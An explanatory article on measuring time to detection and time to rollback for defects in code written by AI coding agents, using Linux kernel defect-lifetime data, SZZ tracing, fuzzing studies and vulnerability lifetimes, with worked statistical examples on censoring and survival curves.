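# Time to detection and rollback as measures of safety for agent-written code

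## What do time to detection and time to rollback measure?

Time to detection and time to rollback measure how an organisation copes with defects already in its code. A defect is a fault in code, whether or not it has yet caused a failure. A regression is a defect that breaks something that worked in an earlier version. Time to detection, or detection latency, runs from when a defect enters the code to when someone first recognises it as a defect. Time to rollback runs from that recognition until the software is back in a working state for the affected users. Both measures predate AI coding agents, which are programs that write, run and change code largely on their own, but they have become more important since these agents began to produce much of the new code at some large software companies.

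### One faulty change from start to finish

In an invented example, a company runs invoicing software for shops. Its programmers keep the source code in a repository, a shared store that preserves every earlier version. On Monday 2 March 2026, an AI agent rewrites the function that calculates invoice due dates and saves the edit as a commit, a recorded set of changes with an author, a date and a short description. The new function adds one to the month and keeps the day. This works for most dates, but for an invoice dated 31 March it produces "31 April", which the program changes to 1 May without warning. The old function gave 30 April.

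The agent opens a pull request, a proposal to add the commit to the main line of development. Automated tests, which run the code and compare its results with the expected ones, miss the defect because none of them uses the last day of a long month. A colleague reviews the change by reading it, then approves it. On 4 March she merges the pull request, which adds the change, and with it the defect, to the main line. Every Tuesday the company makes a release, a numbered version for customers, and then deploys it by installing it on the servers that customers use. It deploys the faulty function on 10 March.

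The defect does no harm for three weeks. On 31 March shops send out the first invoices with a wrong due date. Nobody reports the error until 14 April, when a bookkeeper complains and a support engineer reproduces it. Two days later an engineer finds the culprit, the change that introduced the defect. On 17 April he merges a revert, a new change to the source code that undoes the earlier one. Customers keep using the faulty version until the next Tuesday release, on 21 April.

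| Date | Event | Days since the previous event | Name of the interval | Measure that covers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | The agent writes the change | – | – | – |
| 4 March | A colleague merges it | 2 | Review | Neither |
| 10 March | The company releases and deploys it | 6 | Release delay | Detection latency |
| 31 March | An invoice first triggers the defect | 21 | Dormancy | Detection latency |
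| 14 April | An engineer recognises the defect | 14 | Recognition delay | Detection latency |
| 16 April | An engineer identifies the culprit | 2 | Diagnosis | Time to rollback |
| 17 April | He reverts it in the source code | 1 | Source repair | Time to rollback |
| 21 April | Customers receive a working version | 4 | Delivery | Time to rollback |

Detection latency was 41 days and time to rollback was 7 days, so even an instant rollback would have shortened the episode by only about 15%.

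Time to detection and time to rollback do not measure harm. Exposure, meaning how many users or systems run a defective change and for how long, comes closer. If 500 shops use the software, the exposure is 500 shops for the 42 days from 10 March to 21 April. Even that overstates the harm, because the defect was dormant for the first 21 days.

The company had other ways to restore a working state. A rollback in the strict sense returns a running system or an installed product to an earlier version or state. The company could have reinstalled the early March version on 14 April, before anyone knew which change was at fault, but it would have lost every other improvement made since then. It could also have fixed forward, which means repairing the function with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Time to rollback covers all these methods because it ends when users have a working state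 again. The period during which a change can still be undone cleanly, called the rollback window, ends as later changes come to depend on the faulty one. None of these methods can recall the invoices that the shops have already sent.

### Detection latency and defect lifetime

Few studies measure time to detection directly, because people tend to notice a problem during a support call or in a chat message, often without leaving a reliable record of the date. Repositories, however, record a date for every commit. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Handling regressions*, developers who fix a regression should add a "Fixes:" tag that names the commit that caused it. Anyone can then calculate the time between the two commits.

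Defect lifetime is the time from a defect's entry into the code to its fix, or detection latency plus repair time. In the invoicing case it is 44 days, 41 for detection and 3 for repair. Most studies record lifetime, which sets an upper limit on detection latency. It is close to detection latency when developers repair defects as soon as they learn of them, but a poor estimate of it when a known defect waits a year for repair. Lifetime also excludes the time a fix takes to reach users once it is in the source code, which is the last four days of the example. That delay can be much longer when users install updates themselves, or when an older, still supported release needs a backport, a copy of the fix from the main line.

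Deadlines for repair can leave out even more time. According to the Linux kernel documentation, developers should get a fix into the mainline within two or three days if a regression is severe or bothers many users, and within about three weeks in milder cases. These periods begin only once the change that caused the regression is known. At the invoicing company, the count would have started on 16 April and come to one day. A project could meet every deadline even if its defects went unnoticed for years.

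### Averages, missing endings and comparisons

Defect lifetimes in large projects such as the Linux kernel are long-tailed, meaning that many defects are removed fairly soon but a minority last for years. If ten defects lasted 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 10, 14, 60, 400 and 1,500 days, the median lifetime would be 8 days and the mean 200. The median describes an ordinary defect. For safety the mean often matters more, because multiplying it by the number of defects gives the total time that defects spend in the code. In this example, the two longest-lived defects account for 1,900 of the 2,000 days. Fixing the easy cases sooner could roughly halve the median but barely reduce that total.

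A defect's full lifetime is unknown until the defect is fixed. Suppose that 100 defects enter a code base on the same day and that, 180 days later, developers have fixed 60 of them, taking 30 days on average. An analyst who averages only the fixed defects gets a mean lifetime of 30 days. But the other 40 have already lasted 180 days each, so the mean for all 100 must be at least 90 days. Those 40 lifetimes are censored, which means that observation ended before the defects were fixed. Censoring particularly distorts comparisons between agents and people because agent-written code is young. A defect that an agent merged in June 2026 has an observed lifetime of at most six months in December 2026, however long it eventually lasts, while developers have had ten years to find and fix defects in human code from 2016.

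A survival curve deals with censoring by plotting, for each moment after the start, the estimated share of cases in which the event has not yet happened. The standard way to draw one is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. Whenever events occur, the analyst multiplies the height of the curve by 1 − d/n, where d is the number of cases that have the event at that moment and n the number still under observation just before it. Say that an analyst follows ten merged changes:

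- On day 10, two of the ten need a bug fix, and the curve drops from 1 to 0.8.
- Three others are so recent that their records stop at day 30, which leaves five under observation.
- On day 40, one of those five needs a fix, and the curve drops to 0.8 × 4/5 = 0.64.

Seven of the ten changes had no fix, so a simple count would give 0.70. That is too high, because it includes the three recent changes as if they had reached day 40 without a fix.

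Analysts often compare two groups using the hazard ratio. The hazard is the rate at which an event happens among cases where it hasn't happened yet, and the ratio divides one group's hazard by the other's. If 1,000 human-written and 1,000 agent-written lines are intact on a Monday, and developers correct 10 of the human lines and 15 of the agent lines that week, the hazard ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The ratio doesn't show how common the event is, since two corrections per million human lines and three per million agent lines would also give 1.5. The usual method of estimating it, the Cox proportional hazards model, assumes that the ratio stays the same over time, so a single figure would not show the difference in timing if agents' faults surfaced early and human faults late.

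Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, applied these tools to 182 open-source repositories. They followed the lines that agents and people had added between May 2025 and May 2026 until a later commit modified or removed them, and treated lines still intact at the end as censored. Every line is on record from the day it is merged, so the analyst knows which lines remain unchanged. Studies of defects lack this advantage because they have no record of the defects that nobody has found.

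However, a changed line does not always mean that someone detected a defect, since developers also rewrite lines to add features. Xia and Miller therefore sorted the later commits by purpose and modelled the purposes as competing events, because a line that disappears in a redesign can no longer receive a bug fix. Even then, the date of a corrective commit shows only when the fault was repaired, not when anyone first noticed it.

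### How much new code agents write

Agent-written code is code in a change attributed to an AI coding agent, whether or not a person reviewed it. Companies count it in different ways, so their figures are hard to compare.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the most closely defined figure. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before its coding agent, Claude Code, appeared in February 2025. The figure is the share of lines merged to production that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because the tracing has gaps and the remainder includes automatically generated files that no human typed either. Its leaders' higher estimate of 90% or more also includes scripts and experimental code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental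 Model of Claude Code* (2026) puts the share at roughly 90% in October on the team that builds Claude Code.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on 22 April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). The share was 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). The 75% covers code that AI generated and engineers approved. It does not separate the work of autonomous agents from suggestions that an engineer accepted while typing, so it is best read as an upper limit on agent-written code at Google. A week later, in *Q1 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) said Google's engineers were directing fully autonomous groups of agents, but he did not say how much of the code came from them.

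*Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) also reported in January that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said AI writes 100% of his code, but this claim covers one engineer, not a company. Nobody has measured the share for the software industry as a whole. The closest estimate comes from a survey by the code-analysis firm Sonar of 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025 (EconoTimes).

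### Why the time after the merge matters for agents

Checks before the merge miss some faults, whoever wrote the code. Anthropic examined the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, and estimated that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of them before they reached production and missed the rest. Capable engineers had already missed these bugs, so they are a hard sample and the estimate does not carry over to ordinary faults.

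Agents also strain code review and automated testing. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that after firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision. Anthropic's *Agentic coding is straining CI* reports that the number of automated test jobs at the company grew 25-fold in six months.

One response is to have people review only the changes that seem risky. InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) describes how the Claude Code team combines automated verification and AI review with human approval that depends on risk. Anthropic now also offers agents that review, fix and approve pull requests under a customer's own policies (TechRepublic, *Anthropic Claude Ship*, 2026).

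Wang (2026) writes in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that the team aims for the least human review time that does not raise reverts or incidents. A team with this aim decides how much to check code before a merge based on what happens afterward. But reverts and incidents reflect only the defects that somebody has noticed. If a typical serious defect takes a year to surface, a team that has cut review too far will need about a year to find out.

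The volume of code also matters. The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Suppose the invoicing company's output and defects both grew by the same factor, so that eight defects a month slipped through instead of one. If each defect spends 48 days in the code or in customers' hands between merge and recovery, the total for a month's defects rises from 48 days to 384. To return to the old total, the company would have to stop seven of the eight defects before the merge or cut the time from merge to recovery to six days.

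Fast detection and rollback only help against harm that builds up over time or that someone can reverse. The expected loss therefore depends on how permanent a defect's effects are, as well as on how many defects there are and how long each one acts. The shops can send corrected invoices. If the change of 10 March had published their customers' bank details instead, a rollback within the hour would have repaired the program, but strangers would still have had the details.

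## How long do defects stay in large software projects?

In the open-source projects researchers have measured, developers fix about half of the recorded defects within a year after they enter the code, but some defects last ten or twenty years. Vulnerabilities, the defects that attackers can exploit, usually last longer, and most estimates of their typical lifetime fall between one and four years. These lifetimes include repair time and cover only defects that someone eventually found and fixed.

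The best evidence comes from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers and all Android phones. Its public history goes back more than twenty years, and since 2013 its developers have increasingly recorded which commit caused each defect they fix.

### Twenty years of fixes in the Linux kernel

Kernel developers use the "Fixes:" tag to identify the commit that introduced a bug by its hash, a string of characters that Git, the kernel's version control system, assigns to every commit. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, searched the kernel's whole Git history, from April 2005 to January 2026, for these tags. For each tag, Qu looked up the commit that introduced the bug and subtracted its date from the date of the fix. The search produced 125,183 pairs of commits, of which 123,696 had plausible dates.

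The mean lifetime of a defect was 2.1 years and the median was 0.7 years. Developers fixed 57% of the defects within a year, but 13.5% lasted at least five years and 4.2% at least ten. The oldest, in code for configuring network cards, lasted 20.7 years. Another dated from August 2006, when a developer removed a deadlock but left the kernel counting some network connections twice, so that it never freed their memory. Nobody fixed this until August 2025.

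About 448,000 kernel commits mention a fix in some form, but only about 28% of them carry a proper tag. Qu suspects that the tagged defects are more serious than the rest, since a developer took the trouble to trace them. The dates are also slightly off, because Qu used the day a developer wrote each change, not the day it reached the main line. An error of a few weeks matters much more for a defect that lasted a month than for one that lasted five years.

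### Have kernel developers become faster?

Qu also grouped the defects by the year in which they entered the code:

| Year introduced | Share fixed within a year | Mean lifetime | Defects found so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0% | 9.9 years | 1,033 |
| 2014 | 31% | 3.9 years | 3,991 |
| 2018 | 54% | 1.7 years | 11,334 |
| 2022 | 69% | 0.8 years | 11,090 |

Qu points out that the fall in mean lifetime is largely an effect of censoring, since nobody could have observed a ten-year lifetime for a defect from 2022. Qu considers the share of defects fixed within a year a fairer comparison. Much of the rise in that share, from 0% to 69%, comes from the history of the tag, though Qu calls it real progress, probably due to better automated testing and more reviewers.

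The tag first appeared in its present form, with the hash of the commit that introduced the defect, in October 2013, according to *Bugs and fixes in the kernel history* (Corbet, 2022), an article for the Linux news site LWN. If a defect was introduced in 2010 and fixed six months later, the fix could not carry such a tag, so the defect is missing from Qu's data. Even a defect from the last day of 2010 had to survive for almost three years to be included. The share fixed within a year therefore had to be 0%, however quickly developers worked. The mean of 9.9 years is just as uninformative, since it covers only defects that survived until tagging began. Statisticians call this problem left truncation, meaning that cases that ended before recording began are missing from the data. It differs from censoring, in which cases are recorded but some end after recording stops, so their endings are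 unknown.

The tag then took years to spread. LWN's *Bugs fixed and introduced in each kernel release* lists 2 tags in version 3.12 for defects from earlier releases, 104 in version 3.13 and 2,112 in version 6.0 (October 2022). In *Evaluating SZZ Implementations*, Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2023) counted fewer than 200 tagged commits in 2013 and 11,000 to 13,000 a year from 2019. Many quick fixes for defects from 2014 must have gone untagged, so the 31% figure is too low.

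By 2018 the tag was common, which makes the rise from 54% to 69% between 2018 and 2022 more credible. But censoring affects this comparison too, because each percentage is a share of the defects found so far, and more of the defects from 2022 have yet to be found. *Some 6.16 development statistics* (Corbet, 2025) gives an idea of how many. Version 6.16, released in July 2025, contained 164 fixes for defects from the five releases between March and December 2022, compared with 49 for defects from the five releases between April and December 2018.

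If fixes for the 2022 defects declined steadily from 164 to 49 per release over four years, with five or six releases a year, developers would find about 2,300 more of these defects. The share fixed within a year would then drop from 69% to about 57%. The 2022 defects would by then be as old as the 2018 defects were when Qu found that 54% of them had been fixed within a year. This rough estimate suggests that most of the apparent progress since 2018 could disappear as developers find more of the 2022 defects.

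### Why clearing old defects makes the average look worse

Qu first analyzed only the latest 10,000 tagged fixes, all from 2025. In that sample, defects had a mean lifetime of 2.8 years and a median of 1.0 year, and 19.4% had lasted at least five years. In the full history, the figures were 2.1 years, 0.7 years and 13.5%. Qu attributes the difference to very old defects that developers found in 2025, and treats the higher figures as biased.

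A hypothetical project shows how such a gap arises. It gains 100 defects every year, of which developers fix 80 after six months and 20 after ten years. For the first ten years, they fix only the quick cases. In the eleventh year they also fix the first slow cases, and the mean lifetime of the defects fixed that year is 2.4 years. The mean for all fixes since the project began is only 0.7 years. The single-year figure matches the true mean lifetime of the project's defects, while the full-history figure is too low because most of the slow defects have not been fixed yet. The kernel's true mean could likewise be closer to 2.8 years than to 2.1, or above both.

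In the twelfth year, the project acquires a new tool that exposes another 80 hidden defects with an average age of five years. Fixing them raises the mean lifetime of the defects fixed that year from 2.4 to 3.6 years, even though the code has improved and the 80 defects lasted only half as long as they would have without the tool. Judging a team by the mean age of the defects it fixes would therefore reward it for leaving old defects in place.

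Something similar is probably happening in the kernel now. According to Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release*, developers learned of about 500 vulnerabilities per release around version 6.9, roughly 1,200 with version 7.0 and nearly 2,000 with version 7.2, as AI tools came into use for finding them. Some of these had probably been in the code for years. When Linus Torvalds, who leads kernel development, released version 7.0 in April 2026, he suggested that AI tools would keep finding obscure faults for some time (LWN's *The 7.0 kernel has been released*). Qu's data end before most of this increase, and the mean age of defects fixed in 2026 may well exceed 2.8 years.

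### Counts by release

Corbet used the same tags to ask whether kernel developers fix more defects than they introduce. For each release, Corbet compared the number of fixes for defects from earlier releases with the number of times developers later tagged a fix as correcting a commit from that release. As of December 2022, fixes appeared to overtake new defects at version 5.1, released in 2019, which had 1,420 fixes and 1,223 new defects. Corbet warned that the defect count would grow.

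When Corbet repeated the count for *Development statistics for 6.17* (2025), the crossover had moved to version 5.8. Sixteen releases had come out in the meantime, but the crossover had moved by only about half that many. Defects discovered over those three years showed that several releases that had seemed to reduce the number of defects had actually increased it. Later discoveries could show the same for version 5.8.

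Of the roughly 1,950 fixes that Corbet lists for version 6.16, about 23% corrected defects from releases more than five years old. Some corrected defects from before April 2005, when the kernel's Git history begins. However, the tags do not always mark serious defects. One developer who commented on the 2022 article adds them even to spelling corrections.

Shape of Code's *Lifetime of coding mistakes in the Linux kernel* examined how fixes accumulate after a release. It used 90,760 tagged fixes for versions 3.12 to 6.13 but excluded the last ten versions because their histories were too short, leaving 53 versions. On average, 42% of the fixes made after a release came within 200 days and 58% came later. The later share will grow as the releases are observed for longer.

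After 200 days, the total number of fixes to a release grows roughly with the cube root of time, so it doubles when the release is about eight times as old. A release with 300 fixes by day 200 would reach 600 around day 1,600, more than four years after it came out. This kind of growth slows but never stops, so a release can't be considered free of defects at any age.

### Tracing a fix to its culprit without a tag

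Most projects have nothing like the kernel's tag, and researchers have to work out the culprit themselves. The usual method is SZZ, named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005. It has three steps:

1. Find the commits that fix defects, usually by matching commits to reports in a bug tracker.
2. For every line that a fix removed or changed, look up the commit that last touched it. In Git, the command for this is "git blame".
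3. Discard candidates that cannot be responsible, such as commits made after someone had already reported the defect.

SZZ would have correctly traced the invoicing company's defect in the first section to the agent's commit. The revert removed the line that adds one to the month, and the last commit to touch that line was the agent's. But if a colleague had rearranged the line in April without changing what it did, basic SZZ would have identified her commit as the source. The method also fails when the defect is missing code. A fix that only adds a forgotten check removes no lines for SZZ to trace.

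Lyu and colleagues tested six versions of SZZ on 76,046 kernel fixes for which developers had already identified the commits that introduced the bugs. Precision (the share of flagged commits that had introduced the bugs) and recall (the share of bug-introducing commits that SZZ flagged) were both between 0.40 and 0.60. SZZ had nothing to trace in about 17% of the fixes, mostly because they removed no lines. In more than 13% of cases, the fix changed none of the files that the bug-introducing commit had changed. In one such case, a developer had changed a constant that several files used but forgotten to update one of those files.

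Language models have improved on this. *AgentSZZ* (2026) describes an AI agent that explores a repository with several tools, much as a developer would. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was up to 27% higher than that of earlier methods based on language models, and it found up to four times as many bug-introducing commits that shared no file with the fix. Models may have been trained on older fixes and the commits that introduced those bugs, which would inflate such results. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (2026) therefore added 5,275 pairs of fixes and bug-introducing commits, drawn from kernel fixes published between September 2025 and January 2026.

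When estimating how long defects last, the direction of the errors matters more than their number. A method that traces a defect to the latest edit of a line tends to pick a commit that is too recent, which makes the estimated lifetime too short. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, measured this error on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins were known. The true mean lifetime was 1,248 days, and dating each vulnerability from the most recent commit identified this way underestimated its lifetime by 347 days on average.

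Their own method takes a weighted average of the dates of all suspected commits. It overshot by 117 days on average, but individual estimates were often wrong by more than two years. The researchers therefore used it only for averages over at least 20 vulnerabilities, where errors in opposite directions largely cancel.

### Defects that automated testing finds

OSS-Fuzz separates detection from repair better than most sources. It tests hundreds of open-source projects by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many automatically generated inputs until one makes it fail, and it records when it first detects each failure. In *What Happens When We Fuzz?*, Keller, Meyers and Meneely (2023) combined these dates with the projects' repositories and used SZZ to estimate when each defect entered the code.

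The median lifetime of the defects OSS-Fuzz reported was 324 days, and 59% lasted a year or less. Developers took a median of 2 days to fix a defect once it was reported, so almost all of a typical defect's lifetime passed before it was detected.

However, 47% of the defects that Keller and colleagues traced were older than the project's use of OSS-Fuzz. They had lasted so long partly because nobody had yet tested the code in this way. An earlier study by Ding and Le Goues found a median detection time of 5 days, but it relied on the service's own records, which contain little about the time before it began testing a project. Five days is therefore closer to the time a fuzzer takes to detect a failure in code it already tests, while 324 days is the total time such defects had been in the code.

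Neither figure covers all the defects that fuzzers find. Keller and colleagues started with 44,102 reports but could calculate a lifetime for only 8,048, because many reports did not concern a defect in the code and many others could not be traced to a fix or culprit. SZZ also tends to select recent culprits, so 324 days may be too low.

### Vulnerabilities in Chromium, Firefox and other projects

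Vulnerabilities have been easier to study across projects because public catalogues give each one a CVE number, a standard identifier. Alexopoulos and colleagues linked 5,914 of them to fixes in eleven projects written mainly in C or C++. Lifetimes varied widely, even between two web browsers:

| Project | Vulnerabilities with a known fix | Mean lifetime | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium (the basis of Google Chrome) | 1,580 | 2.1 years | 1.6 years |
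| Firefox | 1,498 | 3.7 years | 3.0 years |
| Linux kernel | 1,473 | 4.7 years | 3.7 years |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 144 | 7.1 years | 6.9 years |
| Tcpdump (network analysis) | 115 | 8.7 years | 8.9 years |
| All eleven projects | 5,914 | 4.1 years | 3.0 years |

The vulnerabilities' lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, which implies a constant hazard. A vulnerability that has survived for five years is about as likely to be fixed in the next year as a new one, so age alone is not a sign that code is safe.

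The lifetimes of kernel defects in general, however, do not fit an exponential distribution. In such a distribution the median is 69% of the mean, but in Qu's data it is a third of the mean, because many defects disappear within weeks while a few last for decades. One likely reason for the difference from vulnerabilities is that developers often fix a dangerous defect before the next release without requesting a CVE number. Vulnerability catalogues therefore miss many of the shortest lifetimes, which helps to explain why kernel vulnerabilities appear to last more than twice as long as kernel defects overall.

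Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that the mean lifetime of vulnerabilities fixed in a given year rose by about 43 days per year. This could mean that developers were introducing fewer vulnerabilities and working through the old ones. Because the distribution of lifetimes kept its exponential shape, the researchers thought it more likely that new vulnerabilities kept arriving at a similar or higher rate while the code base aged. Under either explanation, the rise does not show that developers had become slower. In the invented project above, the mean also jumps in the eleventh year, although nobody has changed how they work.

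Earlier studies reached similar orders of magnitude with cruder methods. Li and Paxson's *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (2017) covered 3,094 vulnerabilities in 682 projects. In half of the projects the median lifetime exceeded 438 days, and a third of all the vulnerabilities had lasted more than three years. These figures are deliberate lower bounds, based on the rule that was later found to underestimate lifetimes by 347 days on average. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) put the typical time before disclosure at 218 weeks (just over four years), followed by 4.4 weeks to produce a fix. GitHub's method probably overestimates the time before disclosure, because security notices often say that a vulnerability affects every version up to a certain one, and GitHub then counted from the oldest version, whether or not it contained the fault.

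Studies that measure from one published version to another give comparable results. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021) found a median of 4.2 years in three widely used encryption libraries. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) found means between 847 and 1,473 days, depending on the package ecosystem (the collection of ready-made components for a programming language or platform). *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* (Iannone, Guadagni and colleagues, 2023) found that half of the vulnerabilities studied had stayed in the code for more than a year.

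### Which defects are missing

The studies report different average lifetimes, but all find that many defects last far longer than the typical one. Where researchers can separate detection from repair, detection takes up most of the time. At GitHub, it accounted for about 98% of the time up to the fix. Faster repair in the source code could therefore shorten most of these lifetimes only slightly.

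All the averages leave out defects that nobody has found. This probably makes them too low, because the defects that are hardest to notice are the most likely to be missing. Researchers cannot estimate the size of this error from fixes alone.

The published lifetimes also leave out defects that developers catch early. Kernel developers discuss changes by email before accepting them, and *Who Writes the Bugs?* (Qu, 2026) notes that Git keeps no record of rejected versions or of faults that reviewers spotted. Some kernel teams also fold a late correction into the original commit before it reaches the main line, according to a developer's comment on Corbet's 2025 article. A defect fixed this way never receives a tag.

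The evidence also comes almost entirely from open-source projects, and much of it from programs written in C or C++. It provides little information about software that a company runs on its own servers, where engineers can watch for failures directly and may notice them within minutes. It also provides little information about mistakes in business rules, such as the invoicing company's due dates, because fuzzers mainly detect crashes and similar failures, and printing the wrong date does not cause a crash.

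None of these studies separates agent-written code from human code, and most of their data predate the widespread use of agents. A direct comparison will take time. If vulnerabilities in agent-written code follow the same exponential curve as those Alexopoulos and colleagues studied, developers will have fixed only about 20% of those introduced in January 2026 by early December of that year.

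## What determines how quickly a defect is noticed?

People notice a defect quickly if the faulty code runs often, if it often fails when it runs, and if someone recognises the failure as a sign of a defect. A defect can stay hidden for years if any one of these conditions rarely holds.

### A simple model

Let r be the number of times a year that the faulty path runs, meaning the sequence of instructions that contains the defect. Let p be the chance that a run fails, and q the chance that someone traces a failure to a defect in the code. The detection rate, λ, is then:

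λ = r × p × q

If the rate λ stays constant, the average detection latency is 1/λ. Suppose a path runs 5,000 times a year across all users, 1% of the runs fail, and people recognise 5% of the failures. That makes 50 failures and 2.5 recognitions a year, so the average latency is 0.4 years, or about five months. If the path ran 500 times a year, the average would be four years.

Doubling any of the three factors halves the average latency, but while any factor is zero, the defect goes unnoticed regardless of the other two. At the invoicing company in the first section, p was zero until 31 March because no earlier invoice after the release fell on the last day of a long month. After that, the defect went unnoticed for another two weeks because q was low.

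The formula covers only defects noticed through a failure. People and AI reviewers can also find a fault by reading the code, which adds a separate rate to λ. In January 2024, a developer of netfilter, the part of the Linux kernel that filters network traffic, noticed a missing check in a feature from 2020. According to Qu, the developer could not make the kernel crash but added a check anyway. The check was incomplete, and a security researcher found a way around it a year later. The formula also assumes that faults are accidental, but a saboteur can choose a trigger that tests are unlikely to reach.

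### Why most defects surface early and some take decades

Suppose that a project has 100 defects. Of these, 55 have a common trigger and an average latency of 0.4 years, as in the first calculation above. The other 45 have a trigger ten times rarer and an average latency of four years. This invented mixture comes close to the lifetimes that Qu measured in the kernel:

| | Invented mixture | Linux kernel |
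|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.6 years | 0.7 years |
| Mean | 2.0 years | 2.1 years |
| Gone within a year | 60% | 57% |
| Lasting at least five years | 13% | 13.5% |
| Lasting at least ten years | 4% | 4.2% |

The match shows that a tenfold difference in how often defects are triggered is enough to produce a short median and a long tail. It does not prove that the kernel has two kinds of defect, because the mixture has three adjustable numbers, other mixtures would fit too, and the kernel figures include repair time.

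In the first three months, people would find about 28 of the 100 defects, 26 of them with the common trigger. A team that stopped watching then would have learned almost nothing about the 45 defects with rare triggers.

### Loud and silent failures

Qu also sorted the kernel's defects by type, using keywords in the commit messages. If the model is right, defects that fail rarely or silently should last longer than those that crash the system at once. The averages broadly fit:

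| Fault type | What goes wrong | Mean lifetime | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race condition | The result depends on which of two simultaneous operations finishes first | 5.1 years | 2.6 years |
| Integer overflow | A number becomes too large for the space reserved for it | 3.9 years | 2.2 years |
| Use-after-free | Code uses memory that it has already released | 3.2 years | 1.4 years |
| Memory leak | Code never releases memory that it no longer needs | 3.1 years | 1.4 years |
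| Null dereference | Code tries to use an object that does not exist | 2.2 years | 0.7 years |
| Deadlock | Two operations wait for each other forever | 2.2 years | 0.8 years |

A null dereference usually causes an immediate crash. A race condition may need timing that occurs once in a million runs, and even then it may only corrupt some data. Deadlocks often depend on timing too, yet on average they lasted less than half as long as race conditions. Qu suggests that this is because a deadlock eventually freezes the system and someone notices, while a race condition may cause a failure far from the faulty code. Information leaks, which expose data without disrupting anything, lasted 4.5 years on average, although Qu found only 71 of them.

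Even among faults that cause obvious failures, some take far longer than usual to detect. The median detection time for null dereferences is only a third of the mean, because some of them cause a crash only in circumstances that almost never arise.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Keyword matching assigned no type to about 68,000 defects. Race conditions are also hard to reproduce, so some of their 5.1 years may be repair time. Some fixes for a "possible race" address faults that nobody has seen cause a failure.

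### Number of users

Having more users shortens detection latency but does not necessarily reduce harm. Suppose a defect causes one failure in a million runs, on a code path that each device runs once a day. With 1,000 devices, a failure occurs about every 2.7 years. With ten million devices, ten failures occur every day. If one failure in 1,000 leads to a useful report, the average detection latency is about 2,700 years for the smaller group and 100 days for the larger one, but both groups have an average of 1,000 failures by the time of that report.

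However, the average number of failures before someone recognises the defect is 1/q, or 1,000 in both cases. The larger group just reaches that number sooner. If each failure destroys a file, users lose about 1,000 files either way. Developers can reduce that loss only by making failures easier to recognise or by triggering them in tests, where they do no harm.

Having more users also does little to reveal defects that appear only under unusual combinations of events, because most people use software in similar ways. Defects in the kernel's IPv4 code, which handles much of the world's internet traffic, last 3.6 years on average, not much less than the 4.2 years for defects in CAN drivers, which connect components in cars and industrial machines and have far fewer users.

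### Testing, fuzzing and monitoring

Defects in the kernel's graphics (GPU) code last only 1.4 years on average, and those in BPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel, last 1.1 years. Qu thinks this is probably because both have dedicated fuzzing systems, while CAN drivers get less testing. The limits of fuzzing could also help explain the IPv4 figure, because Syzkaller, a widely used kernel fuzzer, is good at testing the requests that programs make to the kernel but less effective on network protocols that require a valid sequence of messages.

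These explanations are plausible, but the figures are only correlations, as Qu acknowledges. The subsystems also differ in age, hardware and the kinds of fault they contain. Most of the BPF code dates from 2014 or later, so few of its defects could have lasted 15 years. The averages also depend on the period studied. For networking code, the average was 5.2 years among defects fixed in 2025 and 2.9 years over the full history, while for graphics code it was 1.4 years in both. A better test would compare the same subsystem before and after it gained a fuzzer, alongside similar subsystems that did not.

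Ordinary tests can run a faulty line many times without triggering the defect. The invoicing company's tests missed the defect in the due-date function, even though they may well have run every line of the function. Repeating tests helps only a little with rare timing faults. If a fault appears once in a million runs, 1,000 test runs have about a 0.1% chance of exposing it.

Developers can also use sanitizers to expose silent failures. These tools add checks to a running program and report errors such as the use of released memory, even if the program would otherwise have continued. They raise q but not r. As Qu points out, the kernel's sanitizer for race conditions can flag only the races it observes.

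Monitoring does the same job after release. Engineers typically track crashes, error rates, response times and memory use, so they are likely to notice a server that stops responding. These measurements would not reveal the wrong due dates. To catch that defect, the company could have calculated the due dates of a full year's invoices with both the old and the new function and examined every difference.

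### Do some reviewers find defects faster?

Qu identified 117 "super-reviewers", developers who had each fixed at least 100 defects and had fixed them at least 20% sooner than average. The defects they fixed had lasted 1.1 years on average, compared with 2.1 years across the kernel. Qu estimates that sending risky changes to these developers first would shorten the lifetimes of defects in those changes by 20–30%.

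The comparison is too weak to support that estimate. Qu chose these developers partly because the defects they fixed were young, so some gap was inevitable. If all developers were equally fast and lifetimes varied as much as in the mixture above, about one in ten developers with 100 fixes would pass the 20% threshold by chance.

Luck cannot explain the whole gap, since one developer averaged 0.5 years over 1,242 fixes. But this developer worked mainly on Intel graphics code, where defects tend to be short-lived whoever fixes them. Typing errors, compiler warnings and build problems also tend to be fixed quickly, so a developer who specialises in them could qualify without being good at finding subtle faults. Most importantly, the data only show who wrote the fix, and a user or a fuzzer may have noticed the defect.

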